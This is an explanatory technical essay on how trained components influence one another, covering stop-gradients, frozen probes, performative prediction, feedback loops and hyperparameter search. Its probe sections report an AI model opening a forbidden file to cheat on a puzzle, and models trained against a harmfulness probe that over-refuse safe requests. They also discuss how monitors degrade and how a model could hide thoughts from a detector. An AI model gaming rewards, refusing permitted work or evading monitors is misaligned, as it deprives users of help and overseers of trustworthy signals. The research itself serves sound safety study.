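If gradients flow through a probe's score, one part of the gradient changes which texts the model writes, and another changes the score of a given text. Applying a stop-gradient to the score removes the second part. But the probe still reads the current model's activations, which change with every update, so the same text may get a different score later in training. Developers can prevent this by running the probe on a frozen copy of the model, which reads the text that the training model writes.

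| Evaluator | Does training push directly on the score of a given text? | Can that score change anyway? | Does the evaluator shape the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detached | No | Yes | Yes |
| Frozen copy | No | No | Yes |

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses "frozen" differently. Its frozen probe has fixed weights, but gradients still pass through the probe's score into the model, so the probe is attached, as the table uses the term.

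Freezing an evaluator prevents training from altering it, but the evaluator can still shape the model. In the one-number system, B's reward peaks at 1 throughout training, while $a$ moves towards 1. Developers usually want this influence. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) describes the standard way of training chat models on human preferences, in which developers first train a reward model, or choose a public one, as a stand-in for a true reward they cannot compute. They then use policy gradients, a family of methods that includes REINFORCE, to raise the language model's score on the reward model.

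### Features as Rewards

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, used a frozen copy of a language model to reduce the model's false claims. All the authors worked at Goodfire, so this is the company's own account of its method.

The model was Gemma-3-12B-IT, and the questions required long, factual answers on subjects such as biography, law and medicine. Prasad and colleagues first had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, extract about 5 million claims from Gemma's answers and check them by web search. Gemini found 22.9% of the claims unsupported. The researchers then used these labels to train one probe to find claims and another to judge whether each claim was false.

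When the second probe flags a claim, the student (the copy of Gemma in training) gets a separate prompt asking it to maintain, retract or correct the claim. Two more probes grade the replies, one for retractions and one for corrections. Each reads the activations of the frozen original model as that model processes the student's text, and estimates the probability that the reply dealt with the error. The reward is this probability multiplied by the frozen model's ratings of whether the reply is readable and on topic. Training lasted 360 updates. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 with Gemini and web search would have cost about $344,000, compared with about $3,800 for the probes.

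In tests on new questions, the complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations (false or unsupported claims) than the original model. Of the 58 points, 10 came from the student making fewer errors in the first place, 35 from placing its retractions and corrections inside the answer, which made later errors less likely, and 13 from the retractions and corrections themselves. The system also used the probes after training to flag claims and choose the best of 32 replies to each. When the replies stayed outside the answer, the reduction was 31%.

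The 58% is a poor measure of the effect of training against the probes. The untrained model, using the same flags and placing its own replies inside the answer, achieved a reduction comparable to that 31%. Goodfire's shorter web summary, *Features as Rewards*, reports that 24.9 points of this came from the in-context effect alone. The 10 points are better evidence because they remain when the probes aren't run. The trained model's answers averaged 63.4 claims, against 63.6 before training, so the improvement did not come from making fewer claims. But Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and judged the final answers, so any consistent error in its judgement would affect both. Prasad and colleagues checked samples by hand to guard against this.

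The student's training could not alter the frozen copy, but the student was not isolated from the probes, because their scores made up most of its objective. Different probes would probably have produced a different student, although Prasad and colleagues did not test this.

Fel and colleagues, also at Goodfire, later ran a comparison that comes closer. They trained a language model on an arithmetic puzzle that required combining given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave only a range for the target, and the exact number was in a file the model was told not to open. Ordinary reward training raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a score for a random direction in the activations from the reward made no difference. Subtracting a probe's score for the forbidden action nearly eliminated file opening within about ten updates,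 and the share of puzzles solved honestly rose to between 96% and 98%. This worked whether the score was attached, detached or from a frozen model. It also carried over to a chess task on which they had not trained the model, where the untrained model opened a forbidden file 30% of the time, the ordinarily trained one 99%, and those trained with probe scores at most 0.4%.

### Whether the probes still work on the trained model

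A company that uses a probe in training may also want to use it to monitor the finished model. Prasad and colleagues tested whether the reward probes still worked after training by using them to choose among 32 replies, applying them to either the frozen copy or the trained student. The chosen replies were about equally good. Goodfire concludes that changing the model's behaviour was far easier than changing its representations, but calls the result, which comes from a single training run, "only a first data point".

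The test shows only that the probes could still rank replies. A monitor usually raises an alarm when a score crosses a fixed cutoff, and that cutoff can fail even when the ranking stays accurate. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe that distinguishes problems with derivable answers from problems with underivable ones. After ten training runs in which the model's honest behaviour collapsed, the original probe still ranked the problems well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance). But its average score for underivable problems was now above zero, on the side of the cutoff that should mean "derivable".

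It is also unclear how much the frozen copy helped to keep the probes working. Probes sometimes keep working through reinforcement learning without any such precaution, and sometimes stop working even though no one trained against them. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), a probe's performance fell from 0.864 to 0.714 while the model trained on a coding reward. Training a new probe on each version of the model recovered only part of the drop, reaching 0.792 on the last version.

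Fel and colleagues' comparison of scoring methods is therefore more informative. On the arithmetic puzzle, the original probe's accuracy fell from 98% to 57% when gradients passed through its score, and to 87–90% with the other methods. A newly trained probe reached at least 97% in every case. In a second experiment, they trained two models to give fewer harmful answers. When gradients passed through the original probe, its AUROC dropped from 0.87 to 0.58–0.64 within 50 updates, but it stayed at 0.84 or above when the probe supplied only a reward.

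These results support cutting the gradient, but they provide little evidence for using a frozen copy in particular. In the harmfulness experiment, rewards read from the current model preserved the original probe as well as rewards from the frozen copy, to two decimal places. Each setting was run only once, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

Preserving the probe did not guarantee good behaviour. In the versions Fel and colleagues selected, the frozen-copy reward had lowered the harmfulness score from about 0.70 to 0.01 on both models, but the models refused 14% to 20% of safe requests. With the attached probe, harmfulness fell only to 0.16 and 0.19, and the models refused 2% to 10% of safe requests. With longer training on the frozen-copy reward, answers became long moralizing passages or repeated refusals, which the probe scored as harmless. Fel and colleagues conclude that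 freezing the scoring model protects the representation behind the reward but still lets training optimize the text. They also report that long training can make the original probe less reliable even when the scoring model is frozen. Prasad and colleagues had written that further optimization might plausibly change their own result.

### Separating beliefs from desires

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz have warned against using interpretability tools, such as probes, as a training signal. They argue that if developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds bad thoughts, the model may keep those thoughts in a form the detector misses. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, accepted this argument in a February 2026 post but described a kind of system that would avoid the most direct form of the problem.

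Byrnes uses the human brain as his model, and he takes beliefs and desires to be stored in different places and to learn in different ways. Beliefs change to improve predictions. Desires, in his simplified version, are a learned linear function that scores how good a thought or plan is. Byrnes argues that compassion requires reward to depend on beliefs, because people react to the belief that a friend is suffering even when the friend is far away. The reward then changes what a person wants, but it does not directly change the belief that triggered it. In his words, the loop "doesn't close", because no gradient directly makes the reading of beliefs less faithful.

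In a small version of this, module A represents the beliefs. It learns only from its data, so $a$ goes to 3. A reward is computed from $a$, but it updates only a separate module that chooses actions. If the data is fixed, $a$ ends at 3 whatever the reward is.

In a correction dated 13 February, Byrnes wrote that he had oversimplified. The predictive learning that forms beliefs would not create or strengthen a plan to deceive without triggering the detector. But if such a plan already exists and the system happens to act on it, the reward makes the system more likely to do so again. The system could also learn such a plan gradually, through actions that each earn a little more reward than the last. Both can happen because the score-function estimator reinforces whatever the evaluator rewards, including what it rewards by mistake.

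Byrnes also accepts that reward can indirectly affect the reading of beliefs. He gives the example of people who find the innate reaction to eye contact overwhelming and learn to avoid it. They can still understand what others feel, but the understanding no longer sets off the same reaction. In the one-number system, the module that chooses actions might learn to seek situations in which A sees more 1s than 5s, and $a$ would then fall even though no reward had updated it directly. Byrnes argues that his design is not obviously doomed and deserves more study, but he allows that it may not be viable and does not claim that it would make advanced AI safe.

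Goodfire's frozen copy only partly meets Byrnes's condition. During training, the reward probes read the copy's beliefs, which the reward never changes. But the student has no separate store of beliefs, which Byrnes sees as a huge difference between language models and brains. The reward updates parameters that hold whatever beliefs and desires the student has. When Goodfire runs the probes on the student itself, they read representations that the reward may have changed. One commenter on Byrnes's post suggested using gradient routing to confine such updates to the parameters responsible for desires, but added that a language model might not have any.

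### The dispute over Goodfire's approach

Goodfire's work drew criticism on AI safety researchers' forums. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* sets out the standard objection and asks whether the company's methods escape it. One commenter thought that some ways of connecting interpretability to reward would help and others would make every problem worse, that the field did not yet have a theory to tell them apart, and that Goodfire was probably not working on one.

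Others objected mainly to how the research might be used. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends the research as a normal part of the field that its author and several safety groups had worked on. The author does not know whether using such methods in the most advanced models would do more good than harm, but thinks it would clearly be a mistake not to find out. A critic replied that the complaint was about Goodfire planning to sell leading AI companies help with training on model internals, when interpretability should be kept out of training and used as a test. The author answered that such a plan would be bad and that they would be surprised if Goodfire had it.

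Goodfire's chief scientist, Tom McGrath, gave the company's position in the essay *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He agrees that training through a probe in the obvious way makes the probe less effective without removing the behaviour. But he reports that simple changes, such as reading the reward from a frozen copy, have held up over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. His general principle, "not fighting backprop", is to avoid methods that oppose what gradient descent pushes the model to learn, because training tends to get around them.

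McGrath suggests that developers could train with one set of interpretability tools and test with another. Tools that take little compute would suit training, where they run constantly, while developers could use slower, more thorough ones to examine the model once before release. He calls this and every other proposed solution hypothetical, and says each would need extensive testing before anyone used it on a leading model. He also points out that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how models represent information, which limits how independent the two sets can be.

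Using a frozen copy addresses part of the criticism, since Fel and colleagues' results suggest that cutting the gradient slows the decline of the probes. It does not address the objection about testing. Once a model has trained to score well on an evaluator, a good score is weaker evidence about the model, even if the evaluator has not changed. In the one-number system, B's reward is the same function before and after training, but finding $a$ near 1 after training on that reward shows only that the training worked, not whether 1 was the right value.

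## Influence through the data a module is trained on

When one network chooses a robot's actions and another predicts what the robot's camera will show, the actions determine which recordings the predictor learns from. Training the first network to act differently therefore changes what the second learns, even if no gradient or reward passes from the first to the second.

### The data distribution inside the update

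Module A's average update depends on its loss function and on the distribution of its data. Let $\phi$ be module B's parameters, and let $D_\phi$ be the distribution of A's data when B acts according to those parameters. In the one-number system, with learning rate $\eta$, the average change in $a$ is

$$\Delta a = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_\phi}\big[2(a-x)\big] = -2\eta\,(a - m_\phi),$$

where $m_\phi$ is the mean of the data. B's loss does not appear in this expression, but B's parameters do. A stop-gradient has nothing to block here, because the data reach A as plain numbers.

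If a share $s$ of the data points are 5s and the rest are 1s, the mean is $1 + 4s$. B's actions might change that share, for instance by keeping the robot away from places where its camera records 5s.

| Share of 5s | Value A learns | A's loss on its new data | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| One quarter | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Joint training on both losses moved $a$ only to 2, because the loss on A's data was lowest at 3. The data channel can move $a$ all the way to 1, the best value for B, because it changes which value minimises A's own loss. A's loss also falls along the way, so a developer who watched only A's training curve would see steady improvement. Testing A on the original mix of data would reveal the problem, since the loss on that mix is 8 at $a = 1$ and 4 at $a = 3$.

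B cannot push $a$ outside the range from 1 to 5 unless it can create its own data. Older data also weaken B's influence. If half of A's data date from before B changed its behaviour and the other half contain no 5s, A learns 2. If all of A's data were fixed in advance, B's behaviour could not change them.

### Hidden feedback loops

Two modules can influence each other without any connection in software. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) describes hidden feedback loops, in which two systems influence each other indirectly through the world. For example, one system might select the products on a web page while another selects related reviews. Improving the first can change how often users click on the reviews, and the second then learns from those clicks. The systems can even belong to different companies, as when a bug in one investment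 firm's stock-market model affects how another firm's model bids and buys. No one can put a stop-gradient between those two models because they run in separate programs.

Sculley and colleagues at Google offer these as examples and do not measure how strong such loops are. They note that a loop is harder to notice when it develops gradually, as it may when models update infrequently. Developers may not know that a link exists. If a model writes its predictions to files or logs without access controls, other teams can start using those predictions as inputs without telling anyone.

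The same paper describes a simple form of co-adaptation, in which modules come to fit one another because each trains in conditions the other helped to create. If a model's input signal is badly calibrated, the model probably learns to compensate, so a later correction to the signal can suddenly disrupt it. In the one-number system, if B has its own number $b$ and outputs $a + b$ with a target of 1, it learns $b = -2$ while $a$ is 3. If someone then corrects a fault in A and $a$ becomes 2, B outputs 0 and its squared error rises from 0 to 1, even though A has improved. Engineers could keep B on a frozen version of A until they had checked the new one, but the frozen version might go out of date.

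### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) mathematically analyzes models that change their own data. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction influences the outcome it predicts. For example, if a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Their framework replaces the fixed data distribution of ordinary machine learning with a distribution map $D(\theta)$, which gives the data that result from using a model with parameters $\theta$. The people training the model usually don't know this map. In practice, they retrain as the data shift:

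$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big].$$

Perdomo and colleagues call this repeated risk minimization. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces returns the same model.

The one-number system has such a loop if B reads $a$ and avoids the 5s more strongly the higher $a$ is, so that their share is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{a}{16}$. The mean of A's next data set is then $3 - \tfrac{a}{4}$. If A starts at 3 and trains to completion in each round, $a$ goes to 2.25, then 2.44, 2.39 and 2.40. The stable value is 2.4, where the mean of the next data set equals $a$.

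Whether retraining settles like this depends on how strongly the data react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues call a distribution map $\varepsilon$-sensitive if, for every pair of models,

$$W_1\big(D(\theta), D(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta - \theta'\rVert .$$

Here $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. In the example, raising $a$ by 1 changes a sixteenth of the data from 5s to 1s, a distance of 4, so $\varepsilon$ is $4/16 = 0.25$.

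Their main theorem is that retraining converges to a unique stable point if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$. The constant $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves, and $\beta$ is an upper bound on how fast its gradient changes with the parameters or the data. Both are 2 for A's squared error, so the condition is $\varepsilon < 1$. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. In the example that factor is a quarter, and the successive distances from 2.4 are 0.6, 0.15 and 0.0375.

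With a stronger reaction, repeated training may not converge. If the mean of the next data set is $3 - 1.5(a-3)$, kept between 1 and 5, then $\varepsilon$ is 1.5. The value 3 is still stable, but starting at 3.1 leads to 2.85, then 3.225, and the swings grow until $a$ alternates between 1 and 5.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is missing. If the data changes abruptly as predictions change, there may be no stable point at all. In their example, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between the two forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also notes that stability can break down quickly when the distribution map is not continuous. A module that completely avoided a place once a prediction crossed some threshold would create this kind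 of abrupt change.

The theorem does not cover most neural networks, because their losses are not strongly convex in their parameters. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that retraining is not guaranteed to converge when any of the assumptions fails. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) changes the framework so that the data depend on a network's predictions instead of its parameters. This version suits a system of modules better, because B responds only to A's outputs.

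### What retraining leaves out

A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that are easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a model as its expected loss on its own resulting data, and call a model performatively optimal if it minimizes this risk. In the version of the example that settles at 2.4, the derivative of the performative risk is

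$$\underbrace{(2.5a - 6)}_{\text{data held fixed}} + \underbrace{(0.5a - 1.5)}_{\text{effect of } a \text{ on the data}} .$$

Retraining uses only the first part of the derivative, which is zero at the stable point, 2.4. The whole derivative is zero at 2.5, where the expected loss is 3.625, compared with 3.64 at 2.4. The loss is slightly lower at 2.5 because B avoids more of the 5s, and the remaining data vary less.

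A learner that retrains while treating its data as given therefore has the same built-in stop-gradient as the predictor in Treutlein and Hudson's thought experiment. That predictor announces 0.6, which is performatively stable, and never finds the performatively optimal announcement of 1. Perdomo and colleagues also analyse retraining by single gradient steps, which they note does not require the gradient of the performative risk.

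Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal points lie within $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ of each other, where $L_z$ is an upper bound on how fast the loss changes with the data. This guarantee can be loose. In the example, with $a$ between 1 and 5, the bound is 2 but the true gap is 0.1.

In a system of modules, treating the data as given removes one incentive from A's training but does not isolate A. A's training does not push $a$ to 2.5 to get easier data, but $a$ still ends at 2.4 instead of 3 because B reacts to it.

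### When the influence serves B's objective

B can change A's data without tending to make A better for B. We can see what would create such a tendency by letting B choose in each round between searching everywhere, which leaves the share of 5s at a half, and avoiding the 5s, which cuts it to a quarter. B's reward is $-(a-1)^2$ for the current value of $a$, and A retrains at the end of the round.

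Suppose B learns by REINFORCE, and its training credits each choice only with the reward from the same round. At $a = 3$, both choices earn −4, so on average B learns no preference between them. If the training also counts the next round's reward, avoiding the 5s becomes better, because A will then have moved to 2 and B will earn −1 instead of −4. B's training now favours the choice that changes A in B's favour. (Krueger and colleagues study changes of this kind as auto-induced distributional shift, and a later section covers their experiments.)

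An improvement in B's score is not enough to show that this has happened. Perhaps collecting 5s takes B a long time, and its objective penalizes delay. B would then avoid them anyway, A would still learn 2, and $(a-1)^2$ would still fall from 4 to 1. Experiments that change B's incentives can separate the two cases:

- Developers can train B with the value of $a$ in its reward fixed at 3, while A retrains as usual. If B still avoids the 5s, it does not need the benefit of changing A as a reason to do so.
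- They can change B's preferred value of $a$ from 1 to 5. If B had avoided the 5s in order to lower $a$, it should stop, whereas the delay penalty would still favour avoiding them.

Optimization isolation fails in both cases, because a different objective for B would have led to different data for A. But a change to A that is a side effect of saving time might help or hurt B, while a training process that rewards changes to A will keep finding more of the changes that help B.

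### Actors and critics with separate networks

Many reinforcement learning systems have an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The two often share most of a network. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines what changes when each has its own network and optimizer. The main tests used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with automatically generated levels.

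When the actor and critic are separate networks trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the critic directly affects the actor only through the advantages, which are computed from the critic's estimates. The actor chooses the actions that produce the training data for both networks, so the critic can also affect those data through the actor.

Garcin and colleagues measured how much information each network's internal representation contained about different features of the game. When the actor and critic were separate networks, the critic's representation contained 35% more information about which level the system was playing than the shared network's did, and the actor's contained 20% less. This specialization appeared to help, since separate networks outperformed a shared network that had four times as many parameters.

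Unexpectedly, the actor's representation also contained 37% more information about future reward than the shared network's, although the actor was not trained to predict reward. When the researchers gave the critic an additional objective, that objective often affected the actor too, though more weakly.

One possible explanation was that the actor was learning from the advantages to extract the same information as the critic. Another was that the critic had changed the actor's behaviour, so that the observations themselves contained more information about future reward. To distinguish these, Garcin and colleagues measured how much of the available information the actor's representation kept. It kept 89.3% with a shared network and 90.1% with separate ones, a difference well within the margin of error. The actor was therefore seeing more informative data rather than extracting a larger share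 of the information in it.

The result is less clear for information about levels. MICo, one of the critic's additional objectives, arranges the critic's representation according to differences in value. When MICo was added to the critic, the share of level information that the actor kept rose from 52.3% to 60.4%, although the amount available in the observations did not change significantly. This increase is only about twice its standard error, but it means that some direct transfer between the networks remains possible.

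Garcin and colleagues conclude that the critic biases the actor towards collecting data that suit the critic's objective. Their evidence resembles the test of changing B's preferred value. In most cases, adding an objective related to value made the observations more informative about value, and adding one related to the game's dynamics made pairs of successive observations more informative about the action taken between them. This match between objective and data is better evidence of a directed effect than a change in the data alone would be. But more informative observations do not necessarily lower the critic's loss, and the actor might have collected them even if they had not helped the critic.

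The bias generally made the system play worse. One exception was the combination of MICo on the critic, which was harmful alone, with an objective on the actor that had made no difference alone. Together they improved performance sharply, and the observations became less informative about value. A developer testing the two networks' objectives one at a time would have missed this combination.

### Recommender systems trained in two stages

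Platforms such as YouTube and Pinterest have too many items to examine each one carefully for every user, so several fast models, called nominators, pick a few candidates, and a slower, more accurate ranker chooses which to show. *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when developers train these components independently. Users react only to the items they see, so the ranker's choices determine which feedback the nominators can learn from.

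Hron and colleagues prove that a ranker trained as if it worked alone can keep its performance guarantee if that guarantee holds for any sequence of candidates. The guarantee covers only the ranker's choice among those candidates. A small example from the paper's proof shows that the nominators have no equivalent protection.

In an example from Hron and colleagues, a nominator can propose item 2, with an average reward of 0.5, or item 3, with an average reward of 1. Item 1 has an average reward of 0.25 and belongs to another nominator. The first nominator sees only some of the items' features, and on those features item 1 is the exact negative of item 3, so if its linear model predicts $r$ for item 3, it must predict $-r$ for item 1. When the model trains equally on all three items, the best fit is $r = 0.375$. It predicts 0.5 for item 2, so the nominator proposes item 2 and the ranker never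 receives item 3. Training only on the nominator's own two items fixes this, but Hron and colleagues also construct a case where that fails and training on all the items works.

The example assumes equal feedback on every item, but the result depends on what the ranker has shown. If the nominator's data contained twice as much feedback on item 3 as on item 1, $r$ would rise to about 0.58 and the nominator would correctly choose item 3. Once the nominator settles on item 2, however, the ranker cannot show item 3, so no new feedback arrives to correct the mistake.

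The ranker's influence on the nominators may not serve the ranker's objective, because poor candidates reduce the reward that the whole system, including the ranker, can earn. In Hron and colleagues' experiments with Amazon product data, most of the lost reward came from missing good candidates when there were few nominators, and from the ranker's choices when there were many. Even random nominators can help if there are enough of them. If about 10% of the items give the best reward, ten random nominators would include at least one of those items about 65% of the time.

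Hron and colleagues propose training the nominators jointly, with an additional component that learns which nominator should specialize in which items. On the Amazon data, joint training found more relevant items than dividing the items among nominators at random in most settings, though not with the smallest training set. The improvement came from coordinating the components more closely rather than isolating them. Their proof that failures can occur covers only linear models, and they could not test how common such failures are because they had no access to a commercial system.

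### Models trained on one another's outputs

Generative models influence one another's data more directly, because their outputs can become training examples. Developers often do this on purpose. For example, the image generator DALL·E 3 was trained on captions generated by another model. It also happens by accident when developers collect text or images from the web without knowing which came from a model.

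Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyse networks of generative models in which every model retrains each round on its own real data and on outputs from the previous round, some of which may be its own. A weight $\lambda$ sets how much the generated data count relative to the real data. Wei and colleagues find that if the models start as the ones each developer would get by training separately, retraining in the network generally changes them. It leaves them unchanged if they all have the same real data and would learn the same output distribution from it.

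The one-number system can show the effect if both modules generate data. Let A have real data with mean 3 and B have real data with mean 1, and let each also train on the other's outputs. If each model learns the mean of its combined data exactly, the resting point satisfies

$$a = \frac{3 + \lambda b}{1+\lambda}, \qquad b = \frac{1 + \lambda a}{1+\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, $a$ ends at about 2.33 and $b$ at about 1.67. If the mean of B's real data were 5 instead of 1, $a$ would end at about 3.67. With the original data, $a$ and $b$ both approach 2 as $\lambda$ grows. This is the same compromise that A reached when a programmer added the two losses, although neither model now receives a gradient from the other.

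Whether a network settles near a resting point depends on how strongly each model reacts to changes in the data it receives, and on which models train on which others' outputs. Wei and colleagues combine these two factors into a matrix and prove that the resting point is locally stable if the matrix's spectral radius, which measures long-run amplification, is below 1. With $\lambda = 1$, each model in the example passes on half of any change, so disturbances die out.

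Wei and colleagues also tested four image generators on different, partly overlapping sets of pictures. The models' outputs generally grew alike faster when generated images made up more of the training data or when the network had denser links. The similarity measure is hard to interpret because models can also become different by producing worse images, as seems to have happened when each model trained only on its own outputs. They describe a single run as expensive and report repeated runs only for their simpler, artificial data, so the image results are suggestive at best.

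Much of the related research concerns model collapse, in which generative models get worse as successive generations train on more generated data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data, and says that even a small proportion of generated data can cause it. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites a result that linear models need not collapse if the full original data set remains available, but also cites work in which performance kept declining as researchers added generated data to a fixed original set. Even when keeping real data prevents collapse, it does not restore isolation. In the one-number exchange, A keeps all of its real data and settles at a steady value, but with $\lambda = 1$ that value is 2.33 instead of 3.

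## Hyperparameter search and the choice among training runs

Developers usually train a module several times, with different learning rates, penalties or data mixtures, and keep the version that works best. If they keep the version of module A that works best for module B, B's objective affects A even when A's data are fixed and A receives no gradient or reward from B. The same thing happens when the runs differ only in their random seeds. The size of this effect depends mainly on how much the candidate runs differ, and only weakly on how many there are.

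### Search as two nested problems

Franceschi, Frasconi and colleagues (2018), in *Bilevel Programming for Hyperparameter Optimization and Meta-Learning*, write the inner and outer loops of a hyperparameter search as two nested optimization problems. Training fits the parameters $w$ to an inner objective $L_\lambda$, and the search looks for the hyperparameter $\lambda$ whose trained parameters give the lowest outer objective $E$:

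$$\min_\lambda\; E(w_\lambda) \quad\text{where}\quad w_\lambda = \arg\min_w L_\lambda(w).$$

In the standard case, the inner objective is the training error plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ on large parameters, and the outer objective is the error on held-out data. Both objectives then measure performance on the same task, but the mathematics also applies if the outer objective is another module's loss.

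The one-number system needs only a penalty of $\lambda a^2$ to become an example. A's loss is now $(a-3)^2 + 4 + \lambda a^2$. Its derivative, $2(a-3) + 2\lambda a$, is zero at

$$a_\lambda = \frac{3}{1+\lambda}.$$

A developer trains A to completion with five values of $\lambda$ and computes B's loss, $(a-1)^2$, after each run.

| $\lambda$ | $a$ | A's loss on its data | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
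| 0 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 6.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 9.76 | 0.16 |

The search picks $\lambda = 2$, which gives $a = 1$, the value at which B's loss is lowest. Joint training on both losses reached only $a = 2$. In each of the five runs, A's updates used only the gradient of its own penalized loss, because a stop-gradient blocked the gradient of B's loss. The larger penalty makes A fit its data less well, so a developer who rejected any setting that raised A's loss on its data above 5 would have stopped at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $a = 2$.

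### The derivative that comes back

With many hyperparameters, trying every combination takes too long. An alternative is to compute the hypergradient, which is the derivative of the outer objective with respect to the hyperparameters. For B's loss, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{dL_B}{d\lambda} = \underbrace{2(a_\lambda - 1)}_{\text{derivative of B's loss in } a}\cdot \frac{da_\lambda}{d\lambda}.$$

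The first factor is exactly the derivative that the stop-gradient had removed from A's training. The second describes how the trained value of $a$ responds to the penalty. Training ends where $2(a-3) + 2\lambda a = 0$, whatever the value of $\lambda$, so differentiating this condition with respect to $\lambda$ gives

$$2a + 2(1+\lambda)\frac{da}{d\lambda} = 0, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \frac{da}{d\lambda} = -\frac{a}{1+\lambda} = -\frac{3}{(1+\lambda)^2}.$$

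At $\lambda = 0$, the hypergradient is $4 \times (-3) = -12$. One gradient descent step with a step size of 0.1 raises $\lambda$ to 1.2, and retraining A then gives $a \approx 1.36$. Later steps are much smaller and move $\lambda$ slowly towards 2.

*Natural Hypergradient Descent* (2026) gives the same two steps for any number of parameters. In the notation used here, and with B's loss depending on $\lambda$ only through A, they are

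$$\nabla_\lambda L_B = \left(\frac{\partial \theta_A}{\partial \lambda}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_{\theta_A} L_B, \qquad H\,\frac{\partial \theta_A}{\partial \lambda} = -\frac{\partial^2 L_A}{\partial \theta_A\,\partial \lambda},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss.

A grid search gives the same information without differentiation. As $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 0.5, B's loss falls from 4 to 1. The average slope is −6, between the hypergradients at the two ends (−12 and about −2.67). This is why *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* calls grid search "just an optimization algorithm" applied to whole training runs.

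*Understanding the Generalization of Bilevel Programming in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2026) distinguishes two ways of computing hypergradients. The implicit method uses the condition that training has finished, as above. The iterative method computes a metagradient by backpropagating through the training run. Franceschi and colleagues develop the iterative method, partly because it also covers settings of the training algorithm, such as the learning rate. The implicit method doesn't cover these because it uses only the point where training ends.

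Neither method is easy to use on a large network. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers rarely solve the inner problem exactly, and that the quality of a hypergradient depends on the optimizer and the stopping rule. In the metagradient work, derivatives through standard training routines were often infinite, so the researchers had to design smoother routines to get useful derivatives. Comparing finished runs avoids this problem but requires training many more models.

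### What a search can reach

Like the rule for choosing among saved copies of $a$, a search can select only from what training produces. With penalties of zero or more, $a$ always lies between 0 and 3. If B's loss were $(a-5)^2$, the best choice would be $\lambda = 0$, which leaves $a$ at 3, where A's own loss puts it. (A negative penalty of −0.4 would give $a = 5$, but few developers would include one.)

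Some settings have no effect on the final value. If A trains for long enough on its full data set, any workable learning rate takes $a$ to 3, so a search over learning rates gives B no influence. But if the run lasts only two steps from $a = 0$, a learning rate of about 0.092 leaves $a$ at 1.

The search's control over A also depends on the number of hyperparameters. Suppose A has two parameters that would both be 3 after training without a penalty, and B's loss is lowest when the first is 1 and the second is 3. With one penalty on both, the parameters stay equal, and the search can do no better than setting both to 2, which gives a B loss of 2. With a separate penalty on each, it can reach a B loss of zero. More generally, small changes to $k$ hyperparameters can move A's trained parameters in at most $k$ independent directions. A search over three hyperparameters therefore has very little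 control over the details of a network with a billion parameters.

In 2018, Franceschi and colleagues put the limit at a few dozen hyperparameters for random search and a few hundred for methods that build a model of the results. Gradient-based methods could tune about as many hyperparameters as a network has parameters, and Franceschi and colleagues treated entire layers of a network as hyperparameters.

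Training data offer just as much freedom. In a deliberate attack, researchers used metagradients to alter training images so that a network trained normally on them would do badly on test images. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack had reduced it only to 91%. The network was minimizing its own training loss throughout. When the same researchers used metagradients to tune only the learning-rate schedule, to improve accuracy, they did no better than a grid search. These results are consistent with the idea that what a search can achieve depends on what it may change, although the two experiments also had different goals.

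AI agents have recently started to run such searches. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Critics said he had largely rediscovered AutoML, the automated tuning that large AI companies have used for years. AutoML usually relies on random variation or evolutionary algorithms to choose what to try, while an agent can read research papers and form hypotheses about what might help. If the agent can also rewrite the training code, its search is not limited to a list of settings fixed in advance.

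### Tuning that changed what a model learned

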